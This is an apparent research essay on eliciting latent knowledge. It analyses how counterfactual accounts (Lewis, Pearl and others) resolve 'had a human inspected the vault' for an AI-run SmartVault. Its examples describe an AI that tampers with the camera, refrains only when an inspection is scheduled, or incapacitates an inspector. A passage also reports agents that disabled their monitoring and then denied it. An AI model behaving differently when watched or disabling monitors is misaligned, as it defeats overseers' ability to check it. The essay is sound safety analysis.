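# Counterfactual inspections: what "had a human inspected the vault" should mean when an AI runs the vault

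## The vault, the question and the causal model

An inspection standard is a rule for determining the right answer to a question about something people cannot easily see for themselves. Under such a rule, the right answer to "is the diamond still in the vault?" is whatever a human would have found by going in to look. Usually nobody went in, so the rule relies on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have been true if something had been different. The "had ..." clause, here "had a human inspected the vault", is the counterfactual's antecedent.

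Philosophers and computer scientists have several accounts of what makes a counterfactual true. These accounts agree on most everyday examples, but they disagree when an AI runs the vault, because the AI may act differently when it expects a visitor. A standard for such a system that relies on "what a human would have found" is therefore ambiguous, and in the cases that matter most, the choice of account can change the answer from "no" to "yes".

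### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI works them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. A search procedure tries many sequences. People, or a model trained on their ratings, rate the forecast footage, and the vault carries out the sequence with the highest-rated forecast.

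The design works without anyone understanding the actions, which is both its appeal and its problem. A person can follow some of the action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and one of those may swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. Such a plan gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe, because the rating depends only on the picture. An action that makes the sensors show something other than what is there is called tampering. A search that selects for good pictures can lead to tampering even if the AI has no malice.

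Christiano and colleagues think installing more sensors is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it. Extra sensors may fail against a sophisticated enough plan, and a world in which people must keep adding cameras to protect a diamond from its own security system is unstable. Human inspection has the same problem. In a footnote, they describe a human who visits the vault and writes a report as one more kind of sensor. In the worst case they consider, the AI running the vault incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

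Real systems have since done similar but cruder things. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehavior, and that one of them had removed its monitor and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

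### Two reporters that pass the same training

If a plan involves a fake diamond and the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on screen, then its internal computation must contain information about the fake, unless the forecast is a fluke. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They use the term eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, for the problem of getting those answers to reflect the information in the predictor's computation.

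The natural first attempt is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and people label the footage. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will still do so when the plans are too clever for the labelers.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables with arrows into it. People, on the same simplification, have a Bayes net of their own, with different variables. The predictor's net might hold one variable for each point in space, recording what is at that point. A person's net might hold a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". Two quite different reporters can then come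 out of training:

- The *direct translator* goes through the predictor's points in space, locates the diamond, and sets the person's variable to match. Its answers follow what the predictor has worked out about the room.
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor. It then works out what a person who had seen just those things would conclude, and gives that as the answer.

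If the labelers make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers on the training data and get the same training score. If the labelers do make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. The reporters can also give different answers after training. *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest run by the Alignment Research Center, which also did the original work, describes two worlds that look the same on camera. In one, the diamond is on its pedestal, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

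Researchers still state the problem in these terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses both names unchanged. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prefer "evaluation simulator", because the judge whose verdicts a model learns to copy need not be a person. They prove that training on behavioral feedback alone cannot rule out with certainty that a model will learn to copy those verdicts.

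### Why anyone would define the answer by an inspection

It may seem odd to bring in a hypothetical visitor, since the diamond is either there or it isn't. Christiano and colleagues say that such facts are "not philosophically fraught", and they confine their work to "narrow" questions, whose answers would be unambiguous to somebody who knew what had happened.

Whoever writes the standard faces a practical difficulty. Friedl and colleagues stress that feedback in training cannot depend directly on a variable that the developers do not observe, and once the camera can be tampered with, the presence of the diamond is such a variable. The standard "answer yes if the diamond is really there" is correct, but a labeler has no way to apply it. "Answer with what a person would have found on going in" describes a procedure that people understand and can actually carry out in some fraction of cases.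 They can then record the result in their own words, without translating between the AI's internal variables and their own.

There is a second attraction. The human simulator goes wrong because the person it imitates has seen only the footage. If that person had stood in the vault instead, a reporter imitating them would apparently report correctly whether the diamond was there, and it would matter much less which of the two reporters training had produced.

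An objection to a closely related idea also applies here. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses a proposal to install sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then use the model to predict the readings of sensors that nobody installed. The post raises two worries about these predictions.

One is that every sensor described in training really existed. Given a description of a sensor that does not exist, a well-informed model may ignore the room and forecast what follows from someone having typed that description into the dataset, namely that something odd is going on with the data. To give the intended answer, the model would have to reason about a situation it has strong evidence against, which its training never required.

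The other worry is about what the question means. Suppose an AI searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, and we ask what one more sensor would have shown. The AI would have found that sensor too, so the post concedes that it "may be 'correct'" for the model to give the tampered reading. The same problem applies in full to the inspection standard, because the footnote counts a human visitor as a sensor.

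The phrase "had a human inspected the vault" is ambiguous even without a formal causal model. Suppose the diamond is gone, the camera is showing a recording, and nobody has inspected the vault. One reader imagines a person opening the vault as it stands and finding an empty pedestal. Another points out that visits go on a calendar the AI reads, and that the AI would have left the diamond alone if a visit were coming up, so the person would have found it. Both readings are proper English. The first makes "no" the right answer to "is the diamond still in the vault?", and the second makes it "yes", although the diamond is gone either way.

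Christiano and colleagues list specifying "counterfactuals" among the problems they are not taking on, so the original work does not settle the matter. Comparing the readings properly requires a description of the vault exact enough that each reading gives a definite answer.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is such a description, made up of variables and equations. Each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of its causes.

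Background variables, called *exogenous*, get their values from outside the model. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) describes them as factors whose causal origins are beyond the scope of the model, such as background conditions and noise. All other variables are *endogenous*, and each has exactly one equation.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) introduces the idea with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let MD be 1 if someone drops a match, and let FF be 1 if the forest burns. A background variable U stands for whatever decides the lightning and the match. Suppose that either one is enough to start a fire. Then the equation for FF is

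FF = 1 if L = 1 or MD = 1; otherwise FF = 0.

The equals sign has a direction here. Lightning and matches determine whether there is a fire, and the equation can't be reversed to make the fire determine the lightning.

A *context* assigns a value to every background variable. A model is *acyclic* if no variable depends on itself through a loop of equations. In an acyclic model, the equations have a unique solution for each context (*Mathematical Explanations*, 2024). Working from causes to effects gives the solution. For example, in a context with lightning and no match, L = 1 and MD = 0, so FF = 1.

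The equations are called causal because of what they imply about changes, and the basic change is the *intervention*. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value, leaving the other equations and the context unchanged. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes the result as a new, counterfactual model over the same variables.

In the context with lightning and no match, setting L to 0 leaves MD at 0 because MD keeps its equation. FF is then 0, so without the lightning there would have been no fire. If there is lightning *and* a match, setting L to 0 leaves MD at 1, and the forest still burns. We can also intervene on the effect by setting FF to 0, as if a crew had soaked the forest beforehand. L then stays at 1, because its equation still holds and does not include FF. An intervention on a variable can change its effects but never its causes. In the vault, this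 property determines whether the AI gets to react to the inspector.

### The vault model

The vault needs three background variables, each either 0 or 1:

- U_S is 1 if someone puts an inspection on the schedule.
- U_I is 1 if someone walks in unannounced.
- U_T is 1 if the AI has both the motive and the means to take the diamond.

Six equations do the rest.

| Variable | What it stands for | Equation |
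|---|---|---|
| S | An inspection is on the schedule, where the AI sees it | S = U_S |
| A | The AI removes the diamond and feeds the camera a recording | A = 1 if U_T = 1 and S = 0; otherwise 0 |
| I | A person inspects the vault | I = 1 if S = 1 or U_I = 1; otherwise 0 |
| G | The diamond is present | G = 1 − A |
| C | The camera shows a diamond | C = 1 if G = 1 or A = 1; otherwise 0 |
| R | The inspector's report (1 for "present", 0 for "missing") | R = G if I = 1; otherwise no report |

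The equation for A is the AI's *policy*, its rule for acting on what it observes: take the diamond if able and inclined, unless an inspection is scheduled. The value of A in a given case is the AI's *action*. The policy depends on S but not on I, so the AI responds to the schedule and cannot respond to a person who arrives unannounced. The inspection itself does not affect A or G, so it does not return a stolen diamond to the vault.

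The actual case has U_S = 0, U_I = 0 and U_T = 1. The rest follows from the table. Nobody scheduled an inspection, so S = 0. The AI has motive and means and sees an empty schedule, so A = 1. Neither route to an inspection is open, so I = 0. The diamond is gone, so G = 0. The camera still shows a diamond because of the recording, so C = 1. There is no report for R to record.

Anyone who could see the value of G would know that the true answer to the owner's question is "no". A direct translator gives that answer, but a human simulator answers "yes" because it relies only on the picture. It is unclear what answer the inspection standard gives, because the standard refers to the value of R when somebody has inspected the vault, and the actual case doesn't provide that value.

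The other contexts are a guide to how much hangs on that. When U_T = 0 the diamond never leaves, and any inspector reports it present. With U_T = 1 there are four possibilities:

| U_S | U_I | A | I | G | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none (the actual case) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows each differ from the actual case in one background variable. In both, a person is in the vault, but the two people report opposite things. The two readers who disagreed about the calendar were in effect considering different rows.

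C is 1 in every row of the table, and it would also be 1 in the four contexts with U_T = 0, so in this model the picture carries no information about the diamond. Shortening the equation for C to "C = 1" would leave every entry in the table unchanged, but it would remove the mechanism. As written, the equation gives the picture two sources, the diamond and the recording. If something other than the AI removed the diamond (an intervention that sets G to 0 while A stays at 0), the camera would show an empty pedestal. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* bases its approach on the difference between these sources, asking whether a diamond appears on camera for the "normal reason" or for some other reason.

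The model is crude, and some of what it omits will matter. It leaves out probabilities, outside thieves, and clumsy tampering that a labeler would spot. It also assumes that anyone who inspects the vault finds out the truth and reports it, so the footnote's case of an incapacitated visitor cannot occur. This assumption deliberately favors the inspection standard, because if the standard can go wrong even with an inspector who never errs, training inspectors will not fix it.

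### What a standard has to specify

"Had a human inspected the vault" supposes that I = 1. In the actual case both causes of I are 0 and its equation gives I = 0, so something in the description has to change, and each reading of the clause is a choice about what to change. One could look for the possible world most like the actual one in which a person is inside, allowing a small breach of the usual laws to get the person there. One could intervene, replacing the equation for I with I = 1. Or one could keep every equation and suppose that things had been different earlier, which is called *backtracking*. Backtracking leaves open whether the earlier difference lies in U_S or in U_I, and the table above shows what depends on that choice.

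Some things must be held fixed for the question to remain about the same vault, and the hard part is deciding how much of the AI's conduct to include. A standard might hold the action fixed, so that the AI has taken the diamond whatever the inspector does. It might hold only the policy fixed and let the action depend on what the AI would then have seen. It might even let the policy change, on the grounds that an AI trained in a world with more inspections would have learned a different one.

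The clause also leaves the inspection itself unspecified. An inspector would find something different before the AI acts than afterward. A glance through the door would miss a good fake that a jeweler's test would catch. The Alignment Research Center describes an extreme case in which even the jeweler would be fooled, because an army of tiny machines takes the objects in a room apart and counterfeits the result of almost any experiment a person might try on them. The standard also has to specify whether anyone announces the visit, because in the vault model that alone determines whether S = 1 or S = 0.

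## Reading the clause by closeness of possible worlds

The most popular account of counterfactuals among philosophers compares possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could go, past and future included, and the actual world is one of them. To find out what would have happened had a human inspected the vault, we take the worlds most like ours in which a human does inspect it and check what the inspector finds there.

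Robert Stalnaker gave an early version of this reading in 1968. *Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn 2020) sets it out using a selection function f. For an antecedent A and a world w, f(A, w) is the one world in which A is true and which otherwise differs least from w. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w). If A is true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself. So if somebody did inspect the vault, the right answer is whatever that person found.

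David Lewis's 1973 version allows ties for the closest world. The counterfactual is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. It is also trivially true if no A-world is possible in the relevant sense. If A-worlds don't get closer and closer to ours without end, this means that C is true in all the closest A-worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains.

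On both versions, adding a detail to the antecedent can reverse the verdict. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, it can be true of the same vault that a human inspector would have found the pedestal empty and that a human inspector on a scheduled visit would have found the diamond. Someone writing a standard can therefore change which worlds count by adding a word like "unannounced".

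Neither definition explains what makes one world closer than another, and the answer for the vault depends on it.

### The Nixon objection and Lewis's ranking

In 1975, Kit Fine raised the best-known difficulty with treating closeness as similarity. Suppose Nixon never pressed the nuclear button and no nuclear war ever happens. It still seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a holocaust. But a world where he presses it and a small fault stops the signal looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, so if closeness means similarity, pressing the button would have been harmless.

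Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replies that Fine uses the wrong kind of similarity. We know which counterfactuals about the button are true, so we should work back from them to the similarity that matters. Lewis assumes deterministic laws, so two worlds that obey them perfectly are exactly alike either at all times or at none. He also assumes that nothing can stop the missiles once the signal goes out. He then compares several kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

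In one world, everything matches ours until just before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, in violation of our laws of nature, and after that events follow those laws to the holocaust. Lewis calls such a tiny, local violation a small miracle. It breaks the laws of our world but not those of the world where it happens, since a law can have no exceptions in its own world. This world has to count as the closest to ours.

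One rival for the closest world has no miracle, but under determinism it must differ from ours throughout its past, and we know far too little to work out what that past contains. Another rival adds a second small miracle that makes the signal vanish. After that, it only roughly matches our world, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, the click is on tape, and the wire is slightly warm. An exact match would need a separate breach of law to remove each of those traces, and together those breaches would make a very big miracle.

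For the holocaust world to beat all these rivals, Lewis concludes, closeness must follow four priorities, in this order:

1. Avoid big, widespread, varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local breaches too.
4. Give approximate similarity little weight or none, however much we care about the matter.

### The vault at noon

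The vault model has no clock, so we need to add times to it. At 8:00 someone could schedule a noon visit, but nobody does. At 9:00 the AI sees an empty schedule, removes the diamond and starts the recording. At 11:55 a guard is sitting at a desk down the corridor and isn't thinking of looking in. If a human had inspected the vault at noon, what would they have found?

Two worlds are serious candidates. In the first, a small miracle in the guard's brain at 11:55 prompts the guard to walk to the vault. In the second, a small miracle just before 8:00 prompts a clerk to book a visit, and the AI leaves the diamond alone.

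| | Guard decides at 11:55 | Clerk books a visit at 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Big breaches of law | None | None |
| Perfect match with the actual day | Until 11:55 | Until just before 8:00 |
| Small breaches of law | One | One |
| The afternoon | Alarm, police, an investigation | Quiet, much like the actual one |
| What the inspector finds | An empty pedestal | The diamond |

The second criterion in the ranking decides between the two worlds. Neither has a big miracle, and the guard's world matches ours for nearly four hours longer. The number of small miracles would matter only if both worlds matched ours equally. So a human would have found the pedestal empty, and the answer to "is the diamond still in the vault?" is correctly "no".

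Other candidates for the closest world are no better. A second miracle could put the diamond back while the guard is walking over, but this extra violation of the laws of nature would not restore a perfect match with the actual world, because the guard has already left the desk. A world with no miracle would differ from ours throughout its past, and nobody can say what its vault contains.

The afternoon row repeats Fine's objection. On the actual day nobody discovers the theft, and the staff go home as usual. They would also go home as usual if a scheduled inspector found the diamond in place, but the guard's discovery would disrupt the day. The scheduled visit is therefore the smaller change to the day as a whole. A labeler told only to imagine "the most similar situation in which a human inspected the vault" could easily choose the scheduled visit and record "yes". A standard that relies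 on closeness therefore has to include the ranking, or at least the instruction to keep history unchanged until as late as possible.

### The quarrel and the locked door

The clerk's world is a case of backtracking. Lewis illustrates backtracking with an example he borrows from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if Jim asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would gladly help.

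In a parallel case, an AI controls the vault door and admits inspectors only when everything is in order. The diamond has been stolen, so nobody gets in. One could argue that if an inspector had got in, the diamond would have to have been there, and the inspector would have found it. The AI's rule corresponds to Jim's pride, and the theft corresponds to the quarrel.

Lewis thinks the backtracking argument about Jim can be right in its context, but that people soon drop it. Ordinarily we keep the past as it was and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride and asked anyway. Applied to the vault, this default reading has the latch slip or a relay misfire, so the inspector enters despite the AI's rule, and the pedestal is empty.

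The default is a claim about how people usually talk, and it gives way easily. As Lewis observes, when someone puts forward a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners switch to an interpretation that gives the speaker a chance of being right. This is awkward for anyone auditing the vault. A developer who defends the answer "yes" by saying "nobody could have got in unless all was well" is inviting the auditor to adopt the interpretation on which that defense succeeds. The text of the standard should rule this out in advance. (Some questioners do want a backtracking answer, and there are formal ways to give one, but both are matters for later.)

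### The minutes before noon

The guard's world should diverge from ours at 11:55 rather than at noon, because a guard who is at the desk until noon and in the vault at noon would have to cross the corridor instantly, which takes a big miracle. Lewis gives the example of a match that lies still, a foot from the striking surface, right up to the moment at which we suppose someone strikes it. The match would have to cover that foot in no time. Lewis therefore allows a transition period, a short stretch between the divergence and the antecedent in which history already differs from ours.

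The ranking determines how long before the inspection the two worlds diverge. They must diverge as late as possible, to preserve the perfect match between them, but early enough for the inspector to arrive by ordinary means, without a big miracle. Five minutes is enough if there is a guard down the corridor. If the nearest person with a key lives an hour's drive away, the worlds must diverge at about 11:00 for a noon inspection.

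This matters more here than for most counterfactuals because the AI is part of the transition. Events in the transition follow the ordinary laws, and the ranking does not hold the AI's conduct fixed once the worlds have diverged. In the vault model's equations, the AI cannot respond to an unannounced visitor, but a real system might see the car at the gate. If it can return the diamond within twenty minutes, an inspector who needs an hour finds it in place. The right answer in the closest world is then "yes", even though the actual pedestal has been bare since 9:00.

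Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, discusses a case with the same structure. Suppose everyone in the presidential line of succession was in Washington yesterday afternoon. If a big comet had hit the city then, the United States would have been left without a President. But the comet would have needed weeks or perhaps years on a different course to get there, and in that time astronomers would have seen it and officials would have evacuated the city. Dorr suggests that we can keep the judgment that the country would have been left without a President if we also hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth, including what the astronomers observed. For example, freak arrangements of air molecules could deflect the comet's light whenever someone pointed a telescope at it.

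The equivalent for the vault is to hold fixed what the AI's sensors receive until the inspector opens the door. The ranking doesn't supply this condition, so it has to be added explicitly. One small miracle could stop the light from reaching a camera, but sound, warmth and moving air would still reach the building's hardware. The hardware would then match its actual state only approximately, and approximate match counts for little or nothing in the ranking. Blocking every influence would take the kind of varied miracle that the ranking makes it the top priority to avoid.

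### Ties and vagueness

The transition can also go in more than one way. Suppose two guards sit equally far from the vault. The first would walk over in silence and find the diamond missing. The second would radio the control room before walking over, and the AI would overhear and bring the diamond back from the next room in time. Neither Lewis's semantics nor Stalnaker's then gives a labeler an answer to record. On Lewis's, it is false that a human would have found the diamond and also false that a human would have found it missing. On Stalnaker's, one of the two is true, because the selection function picks a single world, but nothing about the vault determines which.

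Breaking the tie can be worse than leaving it. If the guard with the radio sits ten seconds nearer, that guard's world matches ours for ten seconds longer, and the right answer becomes "yes" merely because of where the guard's desk is. The fourth priority, approximate similarity, could also break the tie, but Lewis does not decide whether it should count for a little or for nothing, since known examples support both answers. If it counts for a little, the closest world is the one with the quiet afternoon, in which the AI covered its tracks. The practical remedy is to describe the visit in the clause itself, including who goes in and whether the AI can detect the approach.

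Lewis accepts that his theory leaves a good deal of vagueness, and counts this in its favor because counterfactuals in ordinary speech are vague too. Depending on the conversation, we can say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. That is reasonable for a theory of English, but two people grading the same answer need to interpret the counterfactual the same way, so a grading standard needs more precision than the theory offers.

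### Does the ranking keep the past fixed?

The four priorities don't favor the past over the future, so a long stretch of perfect match after noon would count for as much as one before it. Lewis relies instead on his view that, in worlds like ours, departing from our history takes a small miracle but rejoining it exactly takes a big one, because every event leaves so many scattered traces.

Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that this is false. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg onto a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. If we trace the exact state of the world at 8:05 backward in time, the egg uncooks, and waves in the air and the pan converge on it and throw it up into its shell. This process requires such delicate coordination that only a tiny, scattered fraction of the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked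 egg on a pan lead back to an intact egg.

If we move a few molecules in the pan and trace the new state backward, the coordination fails, and the egg sits there, cooling and eventually rotting as we go further back. Played forward, this is a world in which the egg began as slime in the pan and un-rotted into a fresh fried egg. Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbor has the event on videotape, but the memory and the tape are false traces produced by similar freak processes. This world contains one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 on. The ranking gives no reason to count it as more distant than a world in which Gretta changes her mind just before 8:00.

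Elga's recipe doesn't by itself produce a competing world for the inspection clause. It is good at removing events, so it would readily produce rivals for "had the AI not removed the diamond". But "had a human inspected the vault" adds an event, and scrambling a few molecules after noon gives us un-rotting eggs, not a guard walking down a corridor at 11:57. The recipe still takes away the general guarantee that the ranking keeps the morning unchanged whatever we suppose about noon.

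In *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences*, Dunn defends Lewis by extending the ranking to laws outside fundamental physics, including the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder tends to increase. A world full of food that un-rots then counts as distant. Dohrn (2020), in *Should Special Science Laws Be Written into the Semantics of Counterfactuals?*, thinks this proposal fails but finds that it exposes the limits of Elga's example.

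A standard for a vault can avoid the dispute by using an analysis that Lewis considers before giving the ranking. It stipulates that history stays exactly as it was until a short transition period before the antecedent, changes no more than necessary during that period, and follows the actual laws afterward. Lewis rejects this analysis because it can't handle suppositions about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and because it rules out time travel by stipulation. Neither objection matters when the question is about a diamond at noon, since that question names a time and doesn't involve time travel.

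### Doing without miracles

Dorr objects to the miracles themselves. If the laws are deterministic, the laws and the distant past together entail that nobody inspects the vault at noon. Had somebody inspected it, either a law would have been broken or the past would have been different all the way back. Lewis accepts that a law would have been broken, but Dorr thinks this has worse consequences than it seems to. He imagines Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, Frank would have spent his whole career defending a false claim. By the same reasoning, if a guard had glanced into the vault, our best physics would have been wrong.

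Dorr prefers to let the past differ, but only microscopically. Lewis had doubted that this was possible, since small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, a world that starts close enough to ours stays as close as we like for as long as we like. Because small differences then grow rapidly, worlds that are nearly indistinguishable from ours until 11:55 diverge within seconds, and in some of them the guard's neurons fire differently and the guard gets up. The morning is unchanged at any scale a person could notice, so the AI still takes the diamond at 9:00 and the guard finds an empty pedestal, as on Lewis's account.

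A defender of Lewis can point out that Dorr's view has a matching cost. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, describes two bets, both offered to someone who is certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is obviously the sensible choice. But on Lewis's view, someone who takes a must believe that taking b would have involved a miracle and paid $11, while someone who takes b must believe that taking a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Causal decision theory, which rates each option by what would happen if one took it, therefore recommends b. Dorr's view leads to the same bad advice if we replace "no miracle" with "the universe began in the state it actually began in", which the bettor is also certain of.

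Gallow's own solution is to keep both the laws and the initial conditions fixed and give up the principle that if two things would have been true, so would anything that follows from them together. Standard theories based on closeness include that principle, so someone who wants to keep the closeness reading intact can't adopt this solution.

Barry Loewer replaces similarity between worlds with objective probabilities in *New Probabilistic Account of Counterfactuals* (2023). Lewis ended his 1979 paper by regretting that he could not connect his asymmetry with the increase of entropy, and Loewer's *Counterfactuals and the second law* begins from that connection. Loewer gets these probabilities by adding the Past Hypothesis and a uniform probability distribution to the dynamical laws. The Past Hypothesis specifies that the early universe was in a particular large-scale state of very low entropy,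 and the distribution covers the microscopic arrangements compatible with that state. Histories described at the large scale then branch much more toward the future than toward the past, partly because the present is full of records of what came before.

This approach needs no miracles, and it suits a reporter that answers in probabilities. Given the site as it was at 11:55, with the pedestal bare and the recording running, a guard who goes in will almost certainly find nothing there. In the case of the two equally distant guards, the approach would give an intermediate probability, whereas Lewis's theory gives no answer. A defender of Lewis can reply that Loewer has to treat the Past Hypothesis as a law, though he acknowledges that most people take it to be a contingent fact.

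A more pressing difficulty for the vault is that someone applying these probabilities still has to choose the time at which to hold the state of the site fixed. Suppose we fix only the state at 7:55 and add that a human is in the vault at noon. If scheduled visits are much more common than visits made on a guard's whim, this visit was probably scheduled, and the inspector probably reports that the diamond is there.

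## Reading the clause as an intervention in a causal model

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals, "had a human inspected the vault" describes an intervention. An intervention never changes the causes of the variable it sets, so we can't infer anything about the morning's schedule from a person's presence in the vault at noon, not even that someone probably scheduled the inspection.

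### Pearl's three steps

The procedure has three steps, as von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers explain in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022):

1. *Abduction.* Infer the background variables from what actually happened. If the evidence doesn't settle them, update their probabilities.
2. *Action.* Replace the equation for the antecedent's variable with the value the antecedent gives it.
3. *Prediction.* Solve the modified equations, using the background variables from the abduction step.

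Their example has the equations X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and ask what would have happened if Y had been 3. Abduction gives U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. We then replace the equation for Y with Y = 3 and solve. X is still 1, because X causes Y and changing Y does not affect it, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

Abduction is what ties the answer to the particular case. The same steps applied to the vault show how much it matters. Suppose the AI has both motive and means (U_T = 1), someone schedules an inspection on 10% of days, and someone walks in unannounced on 1% of days, independently of the schedule. Three similar questions then have very different answers:

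| Question | Chance that the inspector reports the diamond missing |
|---|---|
| Somebody inspected the vault. What did they find? | About 8% |
| If we put somebody in the vault on a random day, what will they find? | 90% |
| Nobody scheduled a visit today and nobody came. What would an inspector have found? | 100% |

The 8% is low because most people who inspect this vault have an appointment. Anyone who answers the owner's question from the record of past inspections is using that figure. But the inspection clause is about a particular day on which nobody came, so the correct figure is the 100%.

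### Setting I and setting S

In the actual case, S = 0, I = 0 and A = 1. Abduction gives U_S = 0, U_I = 0 and U_T = 1. The next step depends on which variable we take the clause to set.

| Variable | Actual case | After setting I = 1 | After setting S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (inspection on the schedule) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A (AI removes the diamond) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I (person inspects) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
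| G (diamond present) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C (camera shows a diamond) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R (inspector's report) | none | 0 | 1 |

Setting the variable I puts an inspector in the vault without changing the AI's calendar, so the AI has still taken the diamond and the inspector reports it missing. Setting S puts the visit on the calendar, so the AI leaves the diamond alone and the inspector reports that it is there. Both calculations correctly apply Pearl's procedure to the same model and evidence, but the diamond is gone in the first and still in the vault in the second. The procedure needs an antecedent that sets a specific variable to a specific value, and the English clause doesn't supply one.

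G is not an effect of I, so setting I = 1 never changes whether the diamond is there, and the report matches the truth in all eight contexts. Setting S = 1 instead makes the report "present" in all eight, including the two in which the AI has taken the diamond.

Abduction also explains why a labeler might prefer to set S. A labeler who sees only the schedule, the visitor log and the picture can infer U_S and U_I but learns nothing about U_T, because the picture is the same in every context. If the clause sets I, their probability that the diamond is missing is just the probability they already gave to U_T = 1. If it sets S, they can answer "yes" with complete confidence without checking the vault, and they should be suspicious of an answer that needs no check.

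### Choosing the variable

One test is to apply the clause to a day when somebody did inspect the vault. Suppose an unannounced visitor finds an empty pedestal because the AI is a thief (U_S = 0, U_I = 1, U_T = 1). Setting I = 1 changes nothing, since I is already 1, and the right answer is whatever the visitor reports. Setting S = 1 replaces that day with one on which the AI behaved, which makes "yes" the right answer despite what the visitor saw. S is the right variable for a different clause, "had someone scheduled an inspection".

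The variable to set, I, should equal 1 exactly when a person is looking at the pedestal. Anything that could warn the AI, such as the calendar or a camera at the gate, needs a separate variable upstream of I. Suppose a visitor needs an hour to drive over, which gives the AI time to put the diamond back. Let P = 1 if someone is on the way and the gate camera shows it, let I = P, and suppose the AI returns the diamond whenever P = 1. If no one is coming and the diamond is gone, setting I = 1 leaves P at 0 and the pedestal bare, while setting P = 1 makes the AI return the diamond.

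Merging these variables removes the choice. Suppose a modeler replaces S and I with a single variable V, for "visit", so that the AI refrains whenever V = 1. Setting V = 1 then always produces a diamond, and no setting of V describes a surprise inspection. The modeler could represent one only by adding a second intervention that holds the AI's action fixed. The modeler may not be able to detect this mistake from the records. If every past inspection was scheduled, S and I had the same value every day, so the merged model fits the log perfectly until a surprise visit occurs.

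Leaving S out causes a different error. If A depends only on U_T, setting I = 1 gives the correct "no" for the actual case. But when a scheduled inspector finds the diamond in place, abduction gives U_T = 0, so every inspection the AI saw coming counts as proof that the AI lacks the motive or the means to steal.

Choosing a variable partly means choosing a time. McHugh (2023), in *Causation and Modality*, imagines a bank that lends 10,000 to anyone with 2,000 in savings and three years of higher education. A customer with the education but no savings asks why the bank refused a loan. The manager says that with 2,000 in savings, the customer would have got it. The customer objects that the savings paid for college, so without spending them the customer would have had no degree and still no loan. McHugh traces the disagreement to timing, since the manager imagines changing the bank balance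 at the time of the application and the customer imagines changing it years earlier. The vault case has the same ambiguity between noon and 8:00. The clause can remove most of this ambiguity by naming the time of the change and saying that everything before then stays as it was.

Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, regards underspecified antecedents as a very general issue for interventionist theories. This is a serious problem for a theory of English, but someone drafting a standard can write a more specific antecedent.

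### Interventions in place of miracles

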